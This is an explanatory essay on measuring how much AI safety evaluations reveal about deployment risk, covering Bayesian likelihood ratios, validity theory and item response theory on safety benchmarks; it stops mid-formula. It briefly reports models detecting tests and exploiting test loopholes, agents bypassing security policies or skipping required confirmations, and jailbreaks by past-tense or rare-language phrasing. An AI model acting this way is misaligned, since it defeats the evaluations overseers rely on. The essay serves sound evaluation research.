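# Measuring how much AI safety evaluations reveal about deployment risk

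## What it means for a safety evaluation to be informative

An AI safety evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, used to judge how likely an AI model is to cause harm. In one common type, testers send a chatbot a few hundred requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a poison, and count how many it refuses. In another, they give the model a simulated office job, with access to email and files, and look for unauthorised actions. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results. Regulators rely on tests too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks, meaning standard test sets, among the indicators for classifying a model's systemic risk.

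*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than a hundred experts with nominees from over thirty countries, gives reasons to doubt the assumption behind all of this, that test results carry information about what happens after release. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that the results of tests before release do "not reliably predict" how useful or risky a model will be in the world. According to the report, many benchmarks fail to measure the capability in question accurately, good benchmark results do not guarantee good behaviour in real use, and no test before release can anticipate every way a model may fail. The report adds that reliable testing "has become harder to conduct" since the January 2025 edition. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could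 escape notice.

That is a judgement about a large literature, not a measurement. "Not reliably" could mean that most tests are worthless, or that some predict well but nobody knows which. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link from test results to real-world harm as unsolved, partly because testers mostly study single models in isolation and seldom involve representative numbers of people. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that the gap must close, but it cites the same international report as its source for the gap. Going further requires a way to work out how much a given result should change someone's beliefs about deployment risk.

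### From one response to a release decision

An item is the smallest part of an evaluation. It is one question, prompt or scenario with its own scored result. For example, an item might ask the model for a nerve-agent recipe, and a grader then marks the reply safe or unsafe. The grader may be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. The share of replies marked unsafe gives a score. An evaluation suite is a set of benchmarks or scenarios whose results people use together to judge a model's safety and decide whether to release it. Whoever makes that decision needs to know the deployment risk, which is how often the released model will cause a given harm in real use, weighted by how severe the harm is.

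For a safety evaluation to inform a deployment decision, several things have to be true. The replies have to be graded correctly, and a polite refusal that reveals the key step may be graded as safe. Each reply has to be typical of the model, since language models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. The test prompts have to represent the many other requests of the same kind. Test conditions have to resemble real use, where people attach documents, persist for twenty turns and write in Swahili. Finally, unsafe replies have to lead to harm at some known rate, because a recipe that anyone can find in a library adds little risk.

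In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, or M ∧ A → I. Even the most modest inference, from empirical error to expected error, needs assumptions. Empirical error is the model's average error on the benchmark's items, and expected error is its average error over endless further items from the same source. The inference holds if the developer did not use the items to build the model, the items are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them.

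None of those assumptions covers deployment, where requests come from a different source. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) adds two requirements for drawing conclusions about deployment: the test inputs must represent real ones, and a pass must reflect a lasting property of the model rather than familiarity with particular prompts.

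An agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) can finish its task and get full marks on a benchmark while bypassing a security policy or failing to ask the user for a required confirmation. Deployers still tend to assume that an agent that scores well is ready for real use, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

### How much a result should change an estimate

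Informativeness is how far a test result should change a well-founded estimate of deployment risk. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Reduce the risk to a yes-or-no matter, whether or not the model has some serious fault, and start from the probability of a fault before the test (the prior). Then:

odds of a fault after the result = odds before × P(result if there is a fault) / P(result if there is none)

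The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the result should change the estimate.

Suppose that 5% of models like the one under test have a particular fault. The evaluation flags 60% of faulty models (its detection rate) and 10% of sound ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of 10,000 such models, 500 are faulty, and the evaluation flags 300 of them and passes 200. It flags 950 of the 9,500 sound models and passes 8,550. So 8,750 models pass, and 200 of those, about 2.3%, are faulty. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so it cuts the odds of a fault by a little more than half. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1, or 6, and raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 24%, so a flagged model is still about three times as likely to be sound as faulty.

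Mutual information combines both outcomes into a single number, the average amount by which a test lowers uncertainty. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, explains it for medicine, where the problem is the same with patients in place of models. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is the sum of p × −log₂ p over all possible states, where p is the probability of each state. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A 5% chance of a fault has 0.29 bits, since one is already fairly sure that the fault is absent. In the example, entropy falls to 0.16 bits after a clean result and rises to 0.80 after a flag, because 24% is closer to 50% than 5% is. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs (87.5% and 12.5%), the average entropy after the test is about 0.24 bits. The test therefore removes roughly 0.05 of the original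 0.29 bits, or about a sixth.

A flag can be informative even when it leaves the tester less certain than before. Benish measures the information in a single result by how far it shifts the probabilities (the relative entropy), not by how certain the tester ends up. By this measure, the flag provides 0.30 bits and the clean result 0.014. Seven in eight runs of this test come back clean and so provide almost no information.

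The table varies the two rates and holds the prior at 5%.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Fault probability after a clean result | Fault probability after a flag | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 2.3% | 24% | 0.049 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.6% | 32% | 0.115 |
| 60% | 1% | 2.1% | 76% | 0.115 |
| 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

Raising an evaluation's detection rate can add as many bits of information as lowering its false alarm rate, but the two improvements help different people, depending on whether they have a clean result or a flag to interpret. Raising detection to 90% makes a clean result meaningful evidence of safety. Cutting false alarms to 1% barely strengthens that evidence, but it makes a flag strong evidence of a problem.

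If an evaluation flags unsafe and acceptable models at the same rate, say 60%, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the result, so the result is no evidence either way. A high attack success rate can hide this problem. Kaur considers a red-teaming campaign, in which testers attack a model to draw out harmful replies, that succeeds against unsafe models 90% of the time. If it also succeeds against acceptable models 90% of the time, a failed campaign is no evidence of safety. If the rate for acceptable models is 85%, five independent campaigns that all fail cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about 7.6. If that rate is 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of 9. Kaur made these figures up for illustration, but a detection rate can never be interpreted without the false-alarm rate.

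Mutual information has its own limitations. It depends on the prior, so the 60%/10% test provides 0.05 bits when 5% of models are faulty but 0.21 bits when half are. It also ignores the stakes. In Benish's comparison, the news that a patient with an even chance of survival has died carries exactly as much information as the news that a coin came up heads, so a test's value for a decision also depends on how much harm errors would do. The 60% and 10% figures are made up, and real values have to come from trying the evaluation on models whose faults are already known.

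### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Detection and false-alarm rates show how well a test works but not why. AI researchers have turned to psychology for explanations. For over a century, psychologists have tested people for qualities that nobody can observe directly, which they call constructs. Intelligence is a construct, and so is a language model's disposition to refuse harmful requests.

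Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat reliability and validity as regions of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. If a model refuses 97% of a set of 400 prompts on Monday and 97% of the same set on Tuesday, the test is reliable, but it may not be measuring a disposition to refuse. Checking that requires a different method, such as having a team try to coax harmful replies from the model in free conversation.

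Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, say that a test has content validity when its items are a sample of the universe the tester is interested in, and that testers achieve this by defining that universe and then sampling it systematically. A refusal suite written only in present-tense English falls short because, as Bengio and colleagues report, people can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data, or just by putting the request in the past tense.

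A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. Suppose models pick the most cautious of four options in one benchmark, and do a task in which the quickest route is unsafe in another. If both benchmarks measure caution, models that do well on one should do well on the other. If they don't, the multiple-choice test is probably the one that fails to measure caution, since models can often find the right option by a shortcut.

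Discriminant validity, conversely, requires that a test not agree too well with measures of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. In the portion they reprint, its subtests correlated at only .23 to .31 with one another, but at .31 to .48 with subtests of the same format from a test of mental alertness. The test therefore gave no grounds for treating social intelligence as a separate trait. Safety benchmarks may have the same problem. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring how much AI helps people do harm, cites meta-analyses in which safety scores often rise with general capability, so a developer can present a model that is merely more capable as safer.

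Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores forecast an outcome observed later, outside the test. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, only whether the block test predicts something that matters on the job. For a safety evaluation, this would mean comparing a model's pre-release score for dangerous medical advice with the rate of such advice in its conversations six months later. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that gives reason to doubt that the two would match. Language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so the scores could not have predicted the difference in error rates.

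External validity is whether a result carries over to other settings. Bengio and colleagues mention a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they do not give the share of bad answers, and almost any system will produce some in 300,000 attempts.

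A test is valid only for particular inferences drawn from its results. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and Salaudeen and colleagues quote this line and build their framework on it. A count of harmful replies to medical questions may well support a claim about those questions, support a claim about medical advice in general less well, and hardly support the claim that the model is trustworthy. Testers need more evidence the further their claims go beyond what they measured.

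Freiesleben and Zezulka credit the psychologist Samuel Messick (1995) with the procedure that follows from this view. The evaluator states the inference they want to draw, lists the conditions under which it would hold, collects evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that validity belongs to the test itself, which is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure causes the scores. Messick treated every kind of validity as part of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues do not adopt this view because a score can be good for prediction even while people dispute what it measures. Their position seems more useful for release decisions, since a regulator can act on a score that predicts harm without waiting for an agreed theory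 of "harmlessness".

### Ranking models and estimating how often they fail

A suite can rank models correctly and still badly misestimate how often each one fails in deployment. For example, three models might fail on 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of a suite's items but comply with 3%, 6% and 12% of harmful requests in real use. The order is the same, but the suite's rates are too low by a factor of thirty. If the best model received a million harmful requests in a year, the suite's rate would imply 1,000 failures, when the true number would be 30,000. A suite can also overestimate failure rates if testers fill it with attacks far more skilled than most users could manage.

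Much of the trouble comes from choices that shift every model's score together, such as harder items, a stricter grader or a different unit of counting. Kaur illustrates the last of these with Anthropic's disclosure about its model Claude 2. The model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts, or 1.2%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the disclosure does not give the number of bad ones. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per response is the one relevant to deployment, because users receive responses, and Kaur notes that readers cannot calculate it from the published figures.

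Chance errors can make it harder to rank two models than to test whether one model's failure rate is below a given level. Kaur calculates that with 299 independent prompts, a model with a true failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between that model and one with a rate of 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model.

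Whether the order or the rate matters depends on the decision. A buyer choosing between two chatbots needs only the order. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the rate, because even the safest model on the market can fail too often. The usual evidence that a benchmark works is a high correlation across models between its scores and some real-world outcome. That correlation can be perfect for the three models above, so it gives the developer no assurance about the rate.

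## Item response theory and what a single test item reveals

A benchmark score counts every item equally. A model that refuses 390 of 400 harmful requests scores 97.5%, whether the ten it answered were crude requests that almost every other model refuses or elaborate ones that most models answer. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for testing people, uses that difference. It estimates both a property of each model and the characteristics of each item from one table of responses. Researchers had already used IRT to shorten tests of what models can do, and in 2026 two groups applied it to safety benchmarks.

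### The two-parameter logistic model

Both groups use the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, which gives the probability P that a particular model responds safely to a particular item:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The symbol θ (theta) stands for the model's position on the trait the items measure, such as a disposition to refuse harmful requests. Psychologists call it "ability", even when the trait is not an ability. The item's difficulty, b, lies on the same scale, and a model whose θ equals b has an even chance of responding safely. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability of a safe response, P, rises around that point. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

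An item with a = 1.5 and b = −2 might be a blunt request for bomb-making instructions that only poorly safeguarded models answer. A model at θ = −2 refuses it half the time, a model at −1 refuses it 82% of the time, and a model at 0 refuses it 95% of the time. If a were 0.5, the model at 0 would refuse only 73% of the time, so the item would separate weak models from average ones much less clearly.

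### How much one response reveals about θ

Suppose a tester knows a and b and wants to estimate θ from a single response x, which is 1 if the reply is safe and 0 if it isn't. The log-likelihood of the response is

ℓ(θ) = x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)

As θ increases, P rises at the rate aP(1 − P). Differentiating ℓ therefore gives a simple slope:

ℓ′(θ) = a(x − P)

The slope shows how hard the response pushes the estimate of θ up or down. If P was already 0.999 and the reply is safe, x − P is 0.001 and the estimate hardly moves. Over the two possible responses the slope averages zero. Its variance is the Fisher information, and since a yes-or-no outcome has variance P(1 − P),

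I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

This is the item information. It peaks at a²/4, where θ = b, and falls away on both sides. When responses are independent the information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. (Fisher information is not the mutual information of the previous section. It measures how precisely a response locates a model at one given level of θ.)

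For the item with a = 1.5 and b = −2, the numbers come out as follows.

| Model's θ | P (safe reply) | Information from one item | Expected unsafe replies in 1,000 such items | Standard error after 1,000 such items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 500 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.10 | 47 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.024 | 11 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.9994 | 0.0012 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

At θ = 3, a thousand easy items leave a standard error of about 0.9. If θ follows a standard normal distribution, that is nearly the gap between an average model and one at the 84th percentile. Three items with the same discrimination and b = 3 would provide more information at this ability level than the thousand easy ones. Even the 0.9 is optimistic, because a model at θ = 3 has a 58% chance of passing all thousand items, in which case the likelihood keeps rising as θ increases and no finite value fits best.

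Easy items can still distinguish between models whose safety levels are far apart. A model at θ = −2 has one chance in 1,024 of passing ten of them, and a model at θ = 3 almost always passes all ten. Ten passes therefore multiply the odds that a model is at θ = 3 rather than θ = −2 by about a thousand. That is enough for a regulator who only wants to exclude very unsafe models, but it won't help a developer choose between two relatively safe ones.

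### Fitting the model to real responses

Evaluators don't know a, b or θ in advance, so they estimate them from a table with a row for each model, a column for each item and a 1 or 0 in each cell. Many graders give scores with more than two levels, so evaluators have to choose a cutoff. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) counted a reply as safe only if it got the grader's highest safety category, which treats a mild lapse the same as a disastrous one.

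If every model passes an item, lowering its difficulty b always improves the fit, so the estimate of b goes to minus infinity, and if every model fails the item, the estimate goes to plus infinity. These items don't distinguish between models, so evaluators drop them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,255 items and had 5,067 left after removing these and the items without usable answers.

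Dropping items with low information is a sensible way to shorten a suite that ranks models, but it is risky when the suite measures safety. A prompt that gets a working poison recipe out of every model on the market may be the most important item in the suite, yet its item information is zero. Anyone who shortens a suite this way should keep a separate list of the items that every model failed.

The evaluator then looks for the item values that make the table most probable. In the usual method, marginal maximum likelihood, the evaluator assumes that θ follows a bell curve across models and averages over that curve to estimate a and b for every item. Holding a and b fixed, the evaluator then finds the most probable θ for each model. The scale is a convention, because adding 1 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A θ of 2 from one pool of models therefore doesn't mean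 the same as a θ of 2 from another.

Psychologists typically have thousands of test-takers, but AI evaluators have many more items than models, which makes the fit unstable. If every model above some θ passes an item and every model below it fails, the item's estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly divided their models into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating items from one half were as discriminating in the other. Those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, both sets of harmful requests, so most of their apparent discrimination was due to chance. When the researchers added priors, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

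Evaluators can also set hard limits on the item parameters. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) keeps discrimination (a) between 1/15 and 15 and difficulty (b) between −2 and 2. Without limits or a similar constraint, a list of "the most informative items" from a few dozen models largely reflects chance.

The one-parameter or Rasch model is simpler than the 2PL because it gives all items the same discrimination, while the three-parameter model is richer because it adds a floor below which P cannot fall. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected the Rasch model on all eight. But the Rasch model did better on seven of the eight under BIC, a stricter criterion that penalises each extra parameter more heavily, though the researchers attributed this to the size of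 the penalty. The floor improved the fit only on HarmBench, and only by one criterion. This may be because a lenient grader passes some bad replies.

### Short fixed tests and adaptive tests

Once the items have values for a and b, a tester can use them to save money. For a short fixed test, the tester adds up each item's information over the range of θ where the models lie and keeps the items with the highest totals. In a greedy version, the tester repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the models' standard errors given the items already chosen, which avoids filling the test with items that are all most informative near the same θ.

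An adaptive test picks different items for different models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) introduced the version that Spagliardi and colleagues applied to safety. The procedure starts with the estimate θ = 0 and gives the model the item that is most informative at that value. After each reply, it updates the estimate and gives the model the most informative remaining item at the new value, until the budget runs out.

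Suppose the pool has items of every difficulty, all with discrimination a = 1.5, and the tester starts from a standard normal prior. The model refuses an item with difficulty b = 0, so the estimate rises to 0.49. It then complies with an item with b = 0.49, and the estimate drops to 0.13, with a standard error of 0.69. If the tester could always find an item whose difficulty matched the model's level, the standard error would be about 0.39 after ten items and 0.26 after 25. Each additional item reduces the standard error by less, and real pools run out of suitable items.

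Spagliardi and colleagues tried this on six benchmarks. Four sets of responses came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and the researchers collected the other two. For each of 70 to 100 random splits, they held out ten models, used the rest to fit the 2PL and choose items, and checked whether a short test ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark. The table gives the length of the shortest adaptive test that reached a rank correlation of 0.90, the correlation for a random subset of that length, and the longest tested length at which random selection still did worse.

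| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive test length | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random | Adaptive ahead up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 38 items |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 260 items |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 9 items |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 68 items |
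| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 63 items |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 234 items |

Six items out of 5,694 is a large saving, but the results elsewhere are mixed. On HarmBench, 17 random items did slightly better than 17 chosen adaptively. On SafetyBench, a random subset reached 0.90 at about 556 items, while the adaptive test didn't reach it at any length tried. This may be because the SafetyBench fit estimated almost 23,000 item values from only 19 models, with the other ten held out.

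Some of the agreement between short tests and full benchmarks is also automatic. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) points out that earlier work on shortening benchmarks compares the short test with an average that includes the same items. This hardly matters when the short test uses six of 5,694 items, but on SimpleSafetyTests it uses 63 of 100, so it makes up most of the average it is supposed to predict.

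Fonseca Rivera and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with eight benchmarks and 192 models. The benchmarks cover refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, harm in context and over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous. Each model answered each item once, at the least random setting. The researchers calibrated on 75% of the models and tested on the rest, over 20 random splits. They compared the chosen items with random subsets that had the same share of items from each benchmark, and used the same regression to estimate full scores from both, so the comparison isolates the choice of items.

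They built three fixed tests of 25 items each, one for each group of benchmarks their analysis had found. The tests had a lower typical error (root mean squared error) than random items: 0.047 versus 0.062 for refusal, 0.041 versus 0.048 for truthfulness, and 0.065 versus 0.067 for contextual harm, which is barely an improvement. Adaptive tests had the largest advantage over random selection when they were very short. With ten items, they estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items the advantage was 4 to 21%, and with 50 items random selection matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score over all eight, random subsets became as accurate as adaptive tests at roughly 55 items, and past 100 the two methods were indistinguishable.

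Careful item selection helps when a test has fewer than about 50 items, with exceptions such as Anthropic Red Team. Whether it's worth the effort depends on the money or expert time each item takes. Spagliardi and colleagues paid about $100 to run SafetyBench and WMDP on 29 models, which produced some 370,000 multiple-choice answers. At that price, a tester can draw 500 items at random instead. If each item takes an expert an afternoon, using ten well-chosen items instead of fifty random ones saves 40 afternoons.

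Random selection has one nasty property, which Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough*, worked out mathematically and checked on 70 text, multimodal and agent benchmarks. On average, random subsets did about as well as tinyBenchmarks, an established IRT-based method. For the text benchmarks, for example, the mean error over six subset sizes was 3.47 percentage points against 3.65. But an occasional draw goes badly wrong, because it happens to contain too many hard or too many easy items, and then all the models' scores shift together. For a subset of k out of N items, the standard deviation of this common shift is

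s = c(k) σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), where c(k) = √((N − k) / (k(N − 1)))

Here M is the number of models, σ is the standard deviation of one model's scores across items (not the logistic function), and ρ is the average correlation between models' item scores. As M grows, the second term under the root approaches zero but ρ remains, so testing more models eventually stops helping. The scores are correlated because models trained on similar data fail on the same items.

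A shift that changes every model's score by the same amount preserves their ranking but makes every failure rate wrong. Ling and colleagues suggest drawing many random subsets of items from a larger pool, running a few cheap models on the whole pool, and keeping the subset on which the models' average scores best match those on the pool. On average, this halved the risk of a large error compared with competing methods.

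### Models near the ceiling

Besides shortening tests, IRT is supposed to distinguish models that all score close to 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial conversations, 67 of the 77 models scored above 0.95. Spagliardi and colleagues report that θ for these models still ranges from 1.19 to 6.06, and that models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units. They give a formula for the standard error of θ but no standard errors for these models.

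Near the ceiling P is close to 1, so a²P(1 − P) is close to a²(1 − P). If all items are alike, the total information is about a² times the expected number of unsafe replies, so a model with f unsafe replies has a standard error of about 1/(a√f). A score of 0.957 on 1,000 items means 43 unsafe replies, and 0.999 means one. With a = 1.5, the standard errors are about 0.10 and 0.67. A gap of nearly five units is far larger than either error, so the two models do differ.

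But the counts, 43 against 1, already show that. Separating a model with three unsafe replies from a model with one is harder. Under the same assumptions, their θ values differ by about 0.73, with a standard error of 0.77, so IRT can't distinguish them, and neither can the raw score.

Most of the apparent resolution comes from stretching the scale. Converting the two scores to log-odds, without IRT, already puts them 3.8 units apart. Under the 2PL with known item parameters, θ depends on a model's responses only through a count of its safe replies, weighted by each item's discrimination. The weights can break ties between models with equal raw scores, but they had little effect on the rankings here. θ and the raw score had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks. Two models with no unsafe replies on the same items get the same θ, and the prior determines how high it is.

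The true uncertainty is larger than these figures. The usual formula treats a and b as known, but their estimates are little better than guesses for items that only one or two models failed. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reports a joint standard error that includes the uncertainty in the item parameters. Spagliardi and colleagues' formula also adds 1 to the information to account for the prior. In the worked example, this would reduce the standard error at θ = 3 from 0.90 to 0.67 without any more responses. The reduction comes from assuming that models lie near θ = 0, which fits poorly with a model at 6.06.

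Saturated benchmarks are common. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked at the four HELM Safety datasets that might measure refusal of harmful requests and found average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94 on three of them. Comparing the safest models requires harder items than these benchmarks contain, and no statistical model can make up for the lack of them.

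### What the 2PL takes for granted

The 2PL assumes that a single trait explains all the responses. Stewart and colleagues tested this on HarmBench, the only one of the four datasets that still had enough variation, with 81 models and 398 items. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted different statistical models to the rest and compared the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when the actual responses were given higher probabilities. The one-trait 2PL scored 0.470, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 63% for the actual response. A model with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258, or about 77%. Adding a floor to the one-trait curve lowered its log-loss to 0.322, closing much of the gap. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise needed three factors to describe their eight benchmarks.

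Spagliardi and colleagues concluded that the assumptions "appear reasonable", at least for benchmarks with one reply per prompt, partly because the 2PL reproduced the share of models passing each item to within 0.04. This is weak support because each item has its own difficulty, so almost any fit will match the item's pass rate, even if it's wrong about which models pass. They acknowledge that the check did not use new data and that safety may not be a single trait.

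*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that, with a single trait, a model with a higher θ has a higher predicted probability of success on every item. If one chatbot is strict about weapons and careless about copyright, and another is the reverse, the 2PL cannot represent both. The paper's alternative gives each model and each item a position in a shared space, so that the distance between them also affects the prediction.

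The curve also only ever rises. For a single harmful request this is fine, since refusing more readily is always better. It fails where both too little and too much of a trait cause trouble. Consider a question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, where a reckless model gives a dangerous answer and a timid one refuses to help a worried parent. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, do offer a curve for such traits. It multiplies a rising logistic curve by a falling one:

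P = A σ(a′(θ − b₁)) σ(a′(b₂ − θ))

The ideal band runs from b₁ to b₂. A rescales the curve so that P reaches 1 in the middle of the band, and a′ is the discrimination, increased for narrow bands. With a = 1.5 and a band from −1 to 1, the probability of success is 1 at θ = 0, about 0.54 at either edge and 0.002 at θ = 3. If one limit goes to infinity, the model reduces to the ordinary 2PL.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the curve on twelve language models and four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They used system prompts to push the models towards one pole or the other, and in most cases the estimated θ followed closely. Adding the traits to a predictor of success on six unrelated benchmarks improved its predictions slightly for benchmarks it had not seen (by 0.019 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing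 and 1 is perfect), but not detectably otherwise. They did not test refusal. A follow-up by Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, provides more than 8,000 items for 28 traits, but the generator's target range for every item extends to one end of the scale, so no item was designed to detect both excess and deficiency. When a second language model judged the acceptable ranges afresh, it matched the intended range exactly for only 30.5% of items. Nobody has yet shown that the curve works for the balance between refusing too little and refusing too much.

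Information can be added across items only if responses are independent once θ is fixed. If a suite contains ten rewordings of the same request and a model responds to them all in the same way, the total information is overstated tenfold, and the calculated standard error is about a third of what it should be.

A short test works for a new model only if that model resembles the ones used to estimate a and b. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item values depend on the pool of models and are not fixed properties of the items. Both 2026 studies held out models at random, which makes prediction easier than it would be in real use. Of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models, 36 belong to the Qwen family, so when a Qwen model was held out, the calibration set usually still included many closely related models.

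Scores are harder to predict for newly released models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used older models on the HELM Lite leaderboard to choose five benchmarks, then used scores on those five to predict newer models' other scores. After correction for an overall shift between old and new models, the share of variance explained was 0.31 lower than with random splits of the same models, and every other selection method lost a similar amount. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) also tests predictions on models released after the training data, and finds that a few scores from the new model help more than additional older models do. For a safety suite, this means trying some items outside the short test on each new release. If developers have trained the next model to refuse everything the last generation answered, items that were at the right difficulty will now be easy and give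 as little information as the example at θ = 3.

### From θ to deployment risk

All this information is about θ, so it is informative about deployment risk only if θ predicts risk, which the fit does not guarantee. On WMDP, Spagliardi and colleagues count a wrong answer to a biology question as the safe response, so a model can get a high θ just because it knows little biology.

If responses are related to risk only through θ, they cannot provide more information about risk than θ does. Suppose that across models θ has a correlation of 0.3 with the logarithm of the harm rate after release, and that both follow a bell curve. Even perfect knowledge of θ would remove 9% of the variance in that logarithm, or about 0.07 bits of uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.8, it would remove 64%, or 0.74 bits. Better items bring an evaluator closer to that limit, but they don't raise it unless they change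 what θ measures.

Neither 2026 study estimated that correlation. Both checked short tests against the full benchmarks, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that reproducing a benchmark with fewer items does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

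## Redundancy among items and among benchmarks

Item response theory adds up information across items as if each one were new evidence, but many safety items largely repeat one another. *Intent Laundering* (2026) compared the 520 prompts in AdvBench and found that over 45% were near-identical to others. Under a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, 16% under the looser definition, compared with 3.5% in its GSM8K comparison sample.

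Items can also be redundant without sharing any wording. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) therefore measures overlap both by the similarity of the prompts' text and by the correlation between models' results on them. A request for a bomb recipe and a request for ransomware are worded differently, but the same models may refuse both. "How do I get into my own wifi network?" and the same question about a neighbour's network differ by only a word or two, but a good model should treat them differently. An evaluator who removes duplicates by wording alone could keep both of the redundant requests and discard one of the useful wifi questions.

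### How many independent items a suite contains

Suppose a tester writes 50 templates, such as "Explain how to make [substance] at home", and fills in each one 20 ways to get 1,000 items. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between responses to two items from the same template, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor called the design effect:

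design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 1,000 items give about as much information as 149 independent ones. If the model passes 90% of them, the usual standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.9 percentage points. The correct standard error is √6.7 times larger, or 2.5 points, which widens the 95% interval from about 88–92% to 85–95%.

Adding more versions of the same 50 templates hardly helps, because the effective number of items can't exceed 50/0.3, or 167. If the tester instead writes 200 templates with five versions each, the design effect is 2.2 and the 1,000 items are equivalent to about 455 independent ones.

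Real suites have groups of unequal size, and nobody knows ρ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a solution from the social sciences into AI evaluation, the clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

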